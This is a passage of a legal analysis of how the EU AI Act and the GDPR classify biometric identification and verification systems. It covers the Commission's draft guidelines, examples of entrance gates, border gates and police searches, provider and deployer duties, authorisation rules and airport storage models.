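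2. Does it establish who someone is, or only confirm a claim? If it only confirms a claim, it is verification, so go to question 5. If it does neither, it is outside point 1(a), although the entries on categorisation and emotion recognition may still cover it.
3. Does the person actively take part in being identified? If so, the identification is not remote, so go to question 5.
4. Does the system compare the person's data with a reference database? If so, it is a remote biometric identification system and therefore high-risk, unless Article 5 bans the use. If not, it is outside point 1(a).
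5. Does the system have another purpose? If so, put that purpose through the same questions. A single remote identification function is enough to make the whole product high-risk.

Seven examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines lie close to the line:

| System | What it compares | Why it is outside point 1(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Face scanner at a power plant | Each arrival with all permitted staff | Staff present themselves |
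| Smart corridor at a venue | Each person walking through with all registered visitors | Registered visitors take part |
| Camera at a stadium entrance | Each arrival with a blacklist | Visitors step in front of it to get in |
| Scanner at a fenced public event | Each arrival with a terrorism watchlist | Visitors stand in a marked zone and face it |
| Custody photograph | The suspect with police files | The suspect is actively involved |
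| Analysis of crime-scene footage | Faces in the footage with one another | It does not establish anyone's identity |
| Roadside fingerprint check | A live print with the print on an ID card | It is verification |

Only the roadside check compares a person with the record of the one identity they claim. The four entrance systems and the custody search are one-to-many, and each would probably be high-risk if the same software used images from a surveillance camera.

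The roadside check falls outside the high-risk entry for remote biometric identification because the officer's device compares the driver's print "solely" with the one on the card. If the driver had no card and the officer used the device to search a national fingerprint database instead, that would be identification. It would probably not be remote, because a driver who knowingly gives a print for the search takes part in it. If the device secretly searched the database during every card check, that would probably count as remote identification.

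### Why the route matters

A provider that relies on verification has to limit the comparison to one claim and one record, but the position of the camera matters much less. For example, software that rechecks a student's face every few minutes during an online exam still compares it with the record of one known candidate, even if the student has forgotten about the camera. The Commission lists authentication for online exams among the systems outside point 1(a).

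The power plant scanner is more likely to count as remote biometric identification because it searches the whole staff list. The operator's safer argument against that classification is that staff present themselves at the entrance. If the operator moved the camera to the ceiling of the turbine hall to record which employees walked past, staff would no longer be presenting themselves and the system would become remote.

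App developers mostly depend on the exclusion for verification. ACT, a trade association for small technology developers, welcomed the exclusion in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high risk AI systems* because many such developers use one-to-one checks solely to confirm a claimed identity. It asked the Commission to add examples such as account login and step-up authentication, an extra identity check before a sensitive action such as a large payment. Both would pass the second question if the app checks only the account holder's record.

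### Three kinds of entrance

The smart corridor actively involves people only if the term is read very broadly. Cameras in a short passage photograph each person from several angles, and software compares the pictures with a database of registered visitors. They can walk into the concert or stadium without stopping, while security staff or automatic doors keep everyone else out.

The Commission reasons that such a corridor serves only to give access and that people who registered for it take part in the identification. It does not discuss people who have not registered, although the cameras capture their faces too and the software has to compare them with the database. This can be defended for most of them, because the search returns no match and the system does not identify them. But someone who wanders into the corridor by mistake has not agreed to anything or stopped in front of a sensor.

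The stadium blacklist needs a different justification, because banned visitors did not register in order to be recognised. The Commission relies instead on the physical layout, which makes everyone step in front of the system to get in. The description of the system as "CCTV" doesn't fit this well, because a camera that films the whole queue would search people's faces before they had presented themselves. An authority would therefore need to check how the system is installed as well as how the product is labelled.

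A walk-through corridor that scans for banned visitors would probably count as remote, even though the Commission exempts both a corridor and a blacklist. Neither justification for those exemptions would apply, because the banned visitors would not have registered and nobody would stop to face a sensor.

The fenced event has the clearest safeguards. A public authority closes off part of a city square and checks everyone who enters against a watchlist of people suspected of involvement in terrorism. Visitors learn about the check in advance from notices and public announcements, and must stand in a marked zone and face the scanner.

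This example also has the highest stakes, because the ban on live police identification applies only to remote systems. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission describes a system that looks for known individuals linked to terrorist groups at a sports event or political gathering. It treats that system as biometric identification, which the police may use live only under an exception to the ban and a national law. The same watchlist could be used at the event in this example, where a fence and a marked spot on the ground would take the system outside both the ban and point 1(a).

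Suppose 50,000 people enter the square and the watchlist has 1,000 names. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, the scanner would wrongly flag about 50 people as possible terrorism suspects. The marked zone should produce better pictures than a camera above a crowd, and staff can check a match on the spot. But the scanner makes as many comparisons as the camera would, and someone who wants to join a political rally in the square can avoid it only by staying away. The Commission's concern that identification deters people from assembling therefore applies here too.

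### The border gate and the stadium gate

The Commission classes a passport gate as remote identification when it checks a traveller's passport photo and simultaneously searches a criminal database. It classes a stadium gate that checks football fans against a blacklist as not remote, although people stand in front of a camera to get through either gate.

The verification exclusion does not explain the difference. The border gate falls outside that exclusion because of the second search, but falling outside it does not make a system remote. The Commission bases its conclusion on the second search without discussing whether the traveller is actively involved.

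The seriousness of a match's consequences does not explain the difference either. A match at the border could lead to an arrest, while a match at the stadium might only mean a wasted journey. But the Commission considers the scanner at the fenced event not remote, even though it searches for terrorism suspects.

The best reading is that people must be actively involved in the particular comparison that identifies them, not just in having their picture taken. The traveller presents themselves for a passport check, but the criminal search happens without their participation. The fan, by contrast, presents themselves for the check that decides whether they are on the blacklist.

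The Commission's wording supports this reading. The Commission treats the metro station's surveillance cameras as remote because passengers are not actively involved "in their identification process".

If the border gate is remote because the traveller does not know about the criminal search, then active involvement depends on what people know. Yet the Commission insists that informing people is not enough. These positions are compatible if active involvement requires people both to know about the comparison and to do something to take part in it, as visitors to the fenced event do. The stadium example mentions only that visitors step forward, so the final guidelines should add that they know about the blacklist.

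On this reading, a border authority might keep its gate outside point 1(a) by displaying a message about the criminal search before travellers look into the camera. The Commission may not have intended that result. It would make little difference at a border, because point 7(d) also applies there, but a private company could use the same argument. A casino, for example, could tell customers at the door that it compares their faces with a list of suspected cheats.

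### Products with several functions

A vendor could not avoid the border gate's high-risk classification by selling the passport check and the criminal search as separate modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint outputs "materially influence" a decision about an individual, such as whether to open the gate. Hogan Lovells notes that the draft leaves some room to exempt strictly procedural or preparatory functions, particularly those that operate independently of the rest of the system.

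Industry groups objected to this approach in the 2026 consultation, though their objections were not specific to biometrics. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the software industry association BSA said that it was "very concerned" and that the approach treats the developer of a component as the developer of the larger high-risk system.

Suppose one company supplies face matching only for passport checks, and an integrator adds the criminal search. BSA worries that the first company would face the high-risk duties for a search it never offered. This could happen, but it does not follow from the classification alone, because the rule on combined systems determines the class of the finished gate, not which company counts as its provider.

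The banking association's response, AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), proposes applying the duties only to the high-risk subsystem and the interfaces needed for compliance. At the border, this would cover the criminal search but not the passport check. The proposal seems workable if the search sends alerts to an officer and the passport check alone controls the gate. It is less convincing if the software merges both results into one decision, because testing the search alone would not show how often the gate stops the wrong person.

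### Custody photographs and coerced samples

The Commission considers a suspect photographed in custody to be actively involved, so searching police files with that photograph is not remote. But its chapter on police authorisation lists samples "taken in custody with coercion" as a source for initial identification. Most of its other examples of initial identification are clearly remote, such as a search with a CCTV image of an attacker, so the list seems to suggest that custody searches are also high-risk.

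The best explanation is that the list only describes searches for which the police need no specific authorisation. The Commission adds that initial identification is subject to the high-risk requirements only if the system is remote, so a search can be initial identification without being high-risk.

The list is also loosely drafted. It includes samples from human remains, which are outside point 1, so it is a poor guide to classification.

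The word "coercion" could still distinguish physical force from legal compulsion. A suspect who faces the camera because the law requires it takes part in the procedure, even if unwillingly. But if officers force a suspect's finger on to a scanner, the suspect does not consciously present it. That suspect is closer to an unconscious person, whom the Commission treats as not actively involved, so the search would probably be remote.

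The provider has to classify the software before selling it, so its intended purpose is a more practical test than how each suspect behaves. If the provider sells the software only for standard custody photographs, an occasional struggle with a suspect does not change that purpose. If the instructions also cover CCTV stills or fingerprints from crime scenes, the whole product is high-risk. Police forces would probably prefer one search tool for all these samples, so the custody example may exempt few products in practice.

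There is a reasonable case for exempting the custody search itself. The pictures are usually good, and the suspect is present, so officers can compare the faces or take another photograph if the result looks wrong.

However, the police can later use the same photograph in a remote search. In one of the Commission's examples, investigators of an armed robbery use the facial template of a suspect already in police records to search footage from nearby transport hubs. The suspect may well have posed for the original photograph but takes no part in the search, and the Commission treats the search as delayed remote identification. This supports the view that active involvement means involvement in the comparison, not in the taking of the photograph.

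### Comparing faces within crime-scene footage

After an attack, police may collect hours of recordings from CCTV cameras and witnesses. Software can group the appearances of each person, car or bag to help investigators work out what happened. The Commission accepts that this may involve comparing faces, tattoos and birthmarks. But it places the software outside point 1(a), because the police do not match anyone against an external database and use only material directly linked to the scene.

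The Commission also relies on the dataset being closed. This is a weak reason, since under Recital 95 the police should also use a closed set of footage for delayed remote identification. A more persuasive reason is that the software is not designed to identify anyone. It may show that the man in one clip also appears in another, but it does not connect him with a name or a police record.

A small change in how investigators use the footage would make the system high-risk. In another of the Commission's examples, a witness to a kidnapping gives the police a video showing the suspect's face. The police make a template of the face and search for it in recordings from other cameras along the suspected escape route. The Commission calls this a targeted search using delayed remote identification. The police do not need to know the suspect's name, and the only stored profile may be the template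 they have just made.

The definition leaves unclear whether a recording of an unknown person can serve as a reference database. The kidnapping example suggests that it can, at least once investigators single out one person and search for them elsewhere. Software that groups every face at the scene would remain outside point 1(a), but the same product would be high-risk if it also let an investigator click on one face and search for it in other footage or in police files.

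Investigators may have only a description, such as a woman in her mid-thirties with dark hair and brown eyes. The Commission does not consider filtering footage by such traits to be remote identification, provided the software makes no template that could identify someone. The filtering may count as biometric categorisation, which is listed separately in point 1(b), but that point covers only sensitive or protected characteristics, such as ethnic origin. A search by hair and eye colour would often fall outside it too.

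### What the consultation said about biometrics

The Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor.

The industry responses are of little help with the disputed examples. ACT supported the verification exclusion without questioning the contrast between the border gate and the stadium. BSA's only comment on biometrics was that classifying sentiment as positive, neutral or negative should not count as recognising emotions.

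According to CADE Project, the civil society group CDT Europe argued that several of the draft's exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, and recommended wider coverage of biometric categorisation and migration management. A wider reading of categorisation could bring in some of the software that filters footage by physical traits. CDT Europe also objected to examples suggesting that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category, because people may rely too heavily on the software's output. That objection would also be relevant if a vendor defended a blacklist by saying that a guard checks every match.

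Ordinary delayed searches are less disputed. In the Commission's earlier consultation in 2025, a civil society organisation's *AI Consultation Submission high risk classification* gave running face recognition on a lawfully obtained CCTV image of a suspect in a serious crime as an example of high-risk use. The Commission's draft now also treats this as high-risk. The organisation also wanted the guidelines to affirm that high-risk status does not weaken the bans in Article 5.

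The European Association for Biometrics (EAB) organised a members-only meeting on 28 May with the Commission's support. EAB's *EU AI Act Public Consultation Workshop* (2026) announced that companies and operators could discuss the biometrics guidelines directly with the Commission there. Biometrics companies may therefore have raised the disputed examples without leaving a public record.

### The separate rule for borders

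Point 7(d) of Annex III covers AI systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration, asylum and border control. It applies to systems intended for public authorities, EU bodies and others acting on their behalf, and it excepts the verification of travel documents. It differs from point 1(a) in several ways:

| | Point 1(a) | Point 7(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Public and private | Public authorities, EU bodies and those acting for them |
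| Setting | Any | Migration, asylum and border control |
| Task | Identifying people | Detecting, recognising or identifying people |
| Biometric data | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Active involvement | Takes a system outside the entry | Makes no difference |
| Exclusion | Biometric verification | Verification of travel documents |

The European Commission justifies this broader rule by pointing to the possible consequences of a match. Officers may immediately order extra screening, refuse entry or detain the person, who has little time or opportunity to contest the result.

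Even a system that cannot tell one person from another can fall under point 7(d). A thermal camera that counts passengers on a train is outside point 1(a) because it only detects that people are present. If a border authority uses a similar camera to find people crossing at an unauthorised place, the system is high-risk under point 7(d). A system that detects people hidden in vehicles and prompts further checks is also high-risk under that point. A camera used exclusively for search and rescue is outside point 7(d), but would be covered if its alerts were also used to send out border patrols.

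A passport gate that searches a criminal database would probably be high-risk under point 7(d) whether or not the traveller is actively involved. In a similar example from the Commission, live face recognition at a border crossing compares travellers with templates in connected systems and reports matches to an operator. The argument about what the traveller knows therefore matters mainly for private gates, which point 7(d) covers only if a company runs them on an authority's behalf.

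An ordinary passport gate is outside point 1(a), but its position is otherwise less clear. The Commission's examples of travel-document verification involve checking the document itself for signs such as a false chip, a morphed photo, unusual ink or a copied signature. The gate also examines the traveller's face, which might count as "recognising" a person.

Comparing the holder with the passport photo is better seen as part of verifying the document, because a genuine passport does not prove that the person carrying it is its owner. In its discussion of point 1(a), the Commission describes the gate's purpose as confirming that the holder is "the legitimate document owner". It also warns that checks on the person, such as testing whether a live face is in front of the camera, may fall under point 7(d). But it refers to such checks within systems that detect or identify people, so the same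 test in a gate that only verifies passports should not change the gate's classification. An explicit example in the final guidelines would settle the question.

Even if the exception removes software that detects morphed photos from point 7(d), the software may still be high-risk under point 7(c), which covers the examination of asylum, visa and residence applications. The Commission lists this kind of document check as high-risk when it is part of deciding whether someone is eligible for a visa.

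### One arena gate, changed three times

An arena might have each season-ticket holder scan a card and look into a camera at the entrance, where software compares the face with the record for that card. This is verification, so the gate is not high-risk under point 1(a).

The arena then adds a hidden search. While the gate checks the card, it also compares the ticket holder's face with a list of 500 people the arena has banned. Ticket holders take part in the card check but don't know about the search, so the comparison with the border gate suggests that the search is remote identification. The whole gate becomes high-risk, and the arena takes on a provider's duties if it made the change itself.

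After complaints, the arena redesigns the entrance. Visitors now stop on a marked spot, and a screen tells them that the gate is checking whether they are on the banned list. The gate opens only when the check is complete. This setup closely resembles the stadium and the fenced event, so the gate is probably outside point 1(a) again. This is the least certain of the four results, because the redesign mainly changes what visitors know, and the Commission does not regard information alone as active involvement.

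Finally, the arena moves the camera to the concourse ceiling to find banned people who got in with someone else's ticket. The list and the software stay the same, but visitors no longer present themselves to a sensor, so the system is high-risk.

Assuming a false match rate of one in a million and equally good pictures, each of the three versions that search the banned list would produce about ten false alerts on a sold-out night. The marked spot takes the gate out of the high-risk category, but the system still makes just as many comparisons with the banned list. The spot's real advantage is a clearer picture than the ceiling camera would take.

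## What high-risk status requires, and when police need authorisation

Suppose a company launches new face-search software in 2028 and sells it to a city police force, which will use it only on recorded material. This is delayed identification, so point 1(a) covers the software. Before the sale, the company has to test the software, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The police force takes on its own duties when it buys the software, and it needs approval from a judge or a similar authority for some searches.

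### Designing and testing the software

Under Article 9, the company must manage risks throughout the product's life. It must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test the software against metrics it set in advance. One foreseeable misuse is an officer treating the first name on a candidate list as the culprit. A better algorithm could make this worse, because officers will trust it more readily, so the company would have to rely on training, warnings and screen design.

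Article 10 requires the company to train and test the software on pictures that are relevant, representative enough for the intended purpose and as free of errors as possible. Passport photos alone would be a poor choice for software that will search with CCTV stills.

To test whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups, the company needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its test photos, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, put the permission to use it in a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, so a police force could run a similar test. The company may use the information only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and must delete it after correcting the bias. It also must not give anyone else access, which could make it harder to commission a test from an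 outside laboratory.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The company must state the level in the instructions. A single figure would be of little use to the police, because changing the threshold changes both the miss rate and the false positive rate, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's test. A useful statement would include both rates, the threshold and the size of the database.

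The software must also keep logs automatically. For remote identification systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page gives the minimum contents:

- when each use started and ended;
- which reference database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- who verified the result.

This minimum does not include the threshold, the scores or the other candidates. A defence lawyer would need that information to find out why the police chose one man from a list of 200, as in the French case of Mr H. It is also unclear what counts as a match when the software always returns a ranked list.

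### Who checks the company's work

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of all systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own compliance. Biometrics is the only area of the list where the Act can require an outside assessment.

Whether a company must use an outside assessor depends on technical standards. The company can assess itself or use an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission issues when standards are missing. It must use an outside assessor if neither exists, or if it has applied only part of the relevant standard. The assessor examines the company's quality management and technical documentation.

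A company can normally choose any notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess these systems. For software meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 74(8), this will be the national data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions. The same regulator will therefore approve the software and later supervise it. It will know the product well but may be slow to admit that it should not have approved it.

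In October 2026, the quality management standard was still the only one published, according to European Parliament Research. Following it would not let the company assess itself, because Article 43(1) refers to standards for the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, logging and human oversight, and quality management is a separate duty under Article 17. If the company had to assess the software today and no common specifications were available, it would need the outside assessment.

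If the other standards are in place before the launch, the company could approve its own police product. It seems odd that this would remove the only independent check on a police face search before its sale, since the risk to the people searched is the same with or without standards. A standard would at least give the company definite tests to pass, and the authorities could still investigate afterwards.

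### Before the first search

As a public authority, the police force must register its use of the software in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, law enforcement entries go into a secure section that the public cannot see, so journalists and residents cannot use the database to find out which force has bought which product. If the force finds that the software is not registered, it must not use the software and must tell the supplier, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

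The force must also assess the likely effect on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the force will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. It must also explain the force's human oversight and what the force will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. For a face search, the people affected include everyone with a photo in the reference database, since any of them could be falsely matched. The force sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

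The 2026 amendment lets the force refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating its contents. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal article, argues that Article 27 is only a minimum and that national authorities may examine a system more strictly before using it, but that the duties of providers are fully harmonised. On this view, a police force could require an independent bias test before using the software, but its government could not make the test a general condition of sale.

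For biometric systems, only public bodies and private organisations that provide public services have to make this assessment, so a shopping centre that bought the software to look for shoplifters would not.

Once the force starts searching, it must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the software, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input it controls is relevant. In a face search the force chooses the picture, so using a heavily edited still would be hard to defend.

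If the force has reason to think the software poses a risk even when officers use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority without undue delay. An EU force with evidence of bias like that in the British police database would probably have to act much sooner than the British authorities did.

### Confirmation by two people

Article 14(5), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, forbids deployers from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the officer who ran the search.

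The second check adds more when it is more independent of the first. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one in ten false candidates and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. But both reviewers see the same lookalike, so when one is fooled, the other often will be too. Seeing the first reviewer's answer would make the second reviewer even less independent, so a careful supplier would hide each answer until both had decided.

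The two-reviewer rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Without such a law, police need two reviewers. A government could therefore waive the rule for police, even though their mistake might get someone detained, while a shop's guards would always need a second person to confirm a suspected shoplifter. The strongest case for a waiver is an emergency with only one trained officer on duty. In an ordinary search of old recordings, there should be time to find a colleague.

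### A robbery investigation, step by step

Article 26(10) requires investigators to obtain authorisation when they use delayed identification in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. It exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect if the identification is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

The European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish an initial identification, in which the police want to know who a person is, from a targeted search, in which they want to know where a suspect is or has been.

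Suppose a man robs a jeweller's shop and a camera records his face.

| Step | What the police do | Authorisation under Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use software to group the appearances of each person in footage from the scene | Not needed, because this is not remote identification |
| 2 | Compare the robber's face with photos in police files | Not needed, because this is initial identification |
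| 3 | Check the top candidate's alibi, height and phone records | Not needed, because there is no face search |
| 4 | Search recordings from nearby stations for the man they now suspect | Needed |
| 5 | Use the software to show, as evidence for the trial, that he appears in the shop's footage | Needed |

The duty to request authorisation begins at step 4, when the police have narrowed the investigation to one suspect and want to trace his movements to arrest him. The Commission normally expects a formal status under national law, such as an official search for a named person, to mark this change. Criminal procedure differs between countries, so the same search could need authorisation earlier in one than in another. Police who postpone the formal step could also postpone the duty, although Article 26(10) refers only to a person "suspected" of an offence.

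A search can be targeted even if police don't know the suspect's name, as in the Commission's kidnapping example, where the search is for an unnamed man. The robbery detectives would therefore probably still need authorisation if they skipped step 2 and looked for the unnamed robber at the stations.

Another example in the draft is hard to reconcile with this. Police ask an airport to search its camera system for a person, using pictures from social media. The Commission classes the first search as initial identification and excludes only further searches after a match. Yet the police already know whom they want, and the airport is trying to locate that person. On the Commission's own two questions, this looks like a targeted search from the start. The final guidelines should either change the example or explain why an airport differs from a railway station.

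The rule also protects suspects more than missing people, victims and witnesses, because police need no authorisation under Article 26(10) to search for people in those groups. The Commission gives the example of police using a witness's driving licence photo to find that person in an indexed copy of social media. Finding a missing child quickly is a strong reason for an exemption, but it is much harder to see why a witness should have less protection from such a search than a suspect.

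### Asking for permission, and being refused

The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The investigators must show that the search is strictly necessary. According to the European Commission, this means considering whom they are looking for, where, and over what period, and whether a less intrusive method would work. In the robbery case, a request for four stations on the afternoon of the crime would be much easier to justify than one for every station over a month.

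The Commission suggests that governments reuse existing authorisation procedures, such as those for intercepting communications, and allows investigators to combine the request with one for other surveillance. Depending on national law, one authorisation may cover a specific group of suspects.

Under Article 26(10), police can request authorisation before a search, or start the search and make the request without undue delay, at most 48 hours after starting. Article 5 is stricter for permitted live searches, where police may ask afterwards only in urgent cases and within 24 hours. Article 26(10) has no urgency condition and sets no deadline for the decision, so police could find and arrest the suspect before a judge has looked at the request.

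If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The Commission interprets the deletion requirement as covering the templates and matches from the search, but not the standard reference database or any original CCTV footage that the police obtained lawfully.

Requesting authorisation after a search is a weaker safeguard than requesting it beforehand, because deleting the data after a refusal cannot undo everything the search led to. If the station search leads officers to a flat where they find the stolen jewellery, and the refusal arrives the next day, Article 26(10) does not specify whether prosecutors may still use the jewellery as evidence. That would probably depend on national criminal procedure.

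### Limits on searches that need no permission

Steps 2 and 4 of the robbery investigation share several other rules, including the ban on untargeted police searches, which applies even where no authorisation is needed. According to the European Commission, untargeted searches include both one-off trawls and regular checks that use face recognition to look for anyone of interest in recordings from transport hubs.

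The ban on adverse decisions based solely on the system's output also applies to both steps. The Commission suggests that police check before an arrest whether the candidate was somewhere else at the time of the crime. In the case of Trevis Williams, phone data would have shown that he was.

Besides sending annual reports, the police must show the supervisory authorities the case-file record of any search on request, except for sensitive operational data.

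Article 26 words the reporting duty more broadly than it needs to, imposing it on "deployers" without mentioning police. Under a literal reading, a broadcaster that uses face recognition on its archive would have to report every year. The Commission's draft treats these rules as applying only to law enforcement purposes, which makes more sense because a broadcaster has no police file in which to record a search.

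### National law

Member states can pass stricter rules, such as requiring a judge's approval for step 2 as well or allowing face searches only for serious crimes.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law directed at Pride marches that also allowed police to use face recognition for any minor offence, including attending a banned march. Once Article 26(10) applies, such searches could conflict with its requirement that they be linked to a criminal offence, the threat of one or a missing person. This would depend largely on whether an offence that Hungary treats as minor counts as criminal under EU law.

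Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to let the security authorities compare faces with publicly available pictures online. The AI Act does not ban all such searches, but the authorities could not build a face database for them by indiscriminate scraping.

### Whether the filter exemption can help

The company could argue that its software is exempt from high-risk status because it only does preparatory work for detectives, but the European Commission's narrow interpretation of the exemption weakens that argument. Recital 53 of the Act gives the company some support, because it lists searching and linking among preparatory tasks. However, the Commission does not regard software that scores or ranks data as performing a narrow procedural task, and a face search does both. A likely name is also too specific to count as preparatory output.

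It is less clear whether the profiling exception would also rule out the exemption. According to the Commission, profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person. Identifying a face in a picture does not obviously evaluate anything about the person. Tracing a suspect's movements comes closer to profiling, because the Commission includes location and movements among the personal aspects that profiling may concern. A tool for targeted searches might therefore count as profiling, while one for initial identification would more likely fail to qualify for the exemption because its output influences the investigation.

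The exemption is more likely to apply outside policing. When a broadcaster uses face recognition to index politicians' appearances in its archive, the task is close to preparatory, and usually nobody makes a decision about the politician as a result. The Commission lists archive recognition as high-risk without discussing whether the exemption could apply.

A provider that relies on the exemption must record why its system does no profiling. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council shortened the required entry in the EU database, so the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons there. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but the public will see less about why a provider claims the exemption.

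### Fines and complaints

For most duties in this area, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million or 7%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. For most fines, the 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to companies slightly above that size. A small supplier with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €600,000 for selling a face search system that it had not properly tested.

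An untargeted search of recordings falls under the lower limits on fines, because Article 26 prohibits it, while an unlawful live search falls under the higher ones. These limits may not matter much to a police force, because Article 99 lets each country decide how far authorities can fine public bodies.

Someone the software wrongly identifies can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of a decision based on the match. To do either, they have to know about the search. The AI Act requires most deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but for police it refers to the data protection directive instead.

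### Software already on the market

If the company had launched the same software in 2026, it could go on selling identical copies for years without coming under the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, systems launched before 2 December 2027 come under those rules only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. The launch date is when the first unit of that type and model lawfully entered the EU market or went into service. A shopping centre could therefore buy a copy in 2029, and neither the centre nor the company would have high-risk duties.

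Both providers and deployers of public authorities' software have until August 2030 to comply, two years and eight months after the duties begin for new products.

The delay may also affect authorisation. Article 111 postpones the Act for "operators", a term that includes deployers, and makes an exception only for the bans in Article 5. Read literally, the Act would not require a police force with older software to seek authorisation, or stop it from making untargeted searches, until August 2030. Data protection or national law might still impose such limits.

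The amendment's preamble justifies the grace period mainly by the time providers need and the burden of recertifying products. These are reasonable grounds for delaying product tests, but they do not explain why police need until 2030 to start asking a judge before they search for a suspect.

The transition could also discourage upgrades. Suppliers regularly release more accurate algorithms, but if installing one counts as a significant design change, the full set of duties would apply early. A police force would then have a reason to keep the less accurate version. The amendment does not define "significant", so the Commission could reduce this problem by explaining how it would treat an updated algorithm.

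### The same engine in a banking app

If the company also sells its matching software to a bank that uses it only for customer logins, the verification exclusion covers that use and most of the duties no longer apply.

| Duty under the AI Act | Police search of recordings | Bank's face login |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, test accuracy and check data quality | Yes | No |
| Keep automatic logs | Yes | No |
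| Have an outside body assess the product | Yes, until suitable standards exist | No |
| Register in the EU database | Yes, in the non-public section | No |
| Have two people confirm a match | Yes, unless a law waives it | No |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Yes | No |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Yes | Yes |

The one duty they share concerns staff knowledge of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, companies and users must take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

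The company must also look for bias in the police product and deal with it, but the AI Act does not require it to look for bias in the banking product. The new Article 4a allows it to use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under the same safeguards, to check for discrimination, such as whether the login software rejects customers from one ethnic group more often than others, but expressly creates no obligation to do so.

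## How data protection law draws its own line

A bank whose face login is subject to almost none of the AI Act's duties must still comply with the GDPR. Under that law, a one-to-one check can need special justification, as a search does, and who controls the stored template matters a great deal. The high-risk list therefore includes some lawful systems and omits some unlawful ones.

### Why both tasks involve protected data

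Article 4(14) of the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition doesn't have this condition. Under the GDPR, a holiday photo is not in itself biometric data, but software can produce biometric data from it by making a template to recognise someone.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6.

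In its *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), the European Data Protection Board treats authentication and identification as distinct functions but places both under Article 9 of the GDPR, because both process biometric data about an identified or identifiable person. On this reading, Article 9 covers a face login that confirms an identity as well as a search that finds one. The GDPR's preamble supports this reading, since it mentions authentication alongside identification when it explains when a photograph becomes biometric data.

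Police work comes under a separate law, Directive 2016/680. Its Article 10 allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only if this is strictly necessary and they apply appropriate safeguards. They also need one of three grounds, which do not include consent: a law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public.

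This test applies even where the AI Act's rules on remote identification do not. For example, if police ran the terrorism watchlist scanner at the Commission's fenced public event, they would still have to show that scanning everyone who enters is strictly necessary.

### Four ways to store a passenger's face

The French data protection authority asked the Board in February 2024 whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to speed up security checks, bag drop, boarding and lounge access. The Board considered four arrangements in its answer, which does not cover border control or policing.

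In the first, the passenger's phone stores the template and displays it as an encrypted QR code. The passenger shows the code at a dedicated pod, which compares the template with the face in front of its camera and then deletes the data.

In the second, the airport keeps all the templates in one database, but each has its own key, which only the passenger holds. The passenger's code tells the pod which encrypted template to fetch, and the pod decrypts it on the spot.

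In the third arrangement, the airport holds the templates and the keys. Passengers enrol shortly before each flight. When they stop at a pod, a central server searches for their face among those of all enrolled passengers expected over several days. The fourth also uses a search, but the airline or its cloud supplier holds the data, possibly for as long as the customer has an account.

| Where the template is | Who controls access to it | Matching | The Board's finding | Class under point 1(a) |
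|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's phone | Passenger | One-to-one | Compatible in principle | Not high-risk, because it is verification |
| Airport database | Passenger, through a personal key | One-to-one | Compatible in principle | Not high-risk, because it is verification |
| Airport database | Airport | One-to-many | Not compatible | Probably not high-risk, because passengers take part |
| Airline's cloud | Airline or its supplier | One-to-many | Not compatible | Probably not high-risk, if passengers take part |

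The last column applies the European Commission's draft guidelines to the Board's four cases. Passengers who stop at a pod to be recognised resemble the staff at the power plant scanner, so even a one-to-many search is probably not remote. All four cases would then fall outside point 1(a), although the Board found two of them incompatible with the GDPR.

### Why control over the template mattered

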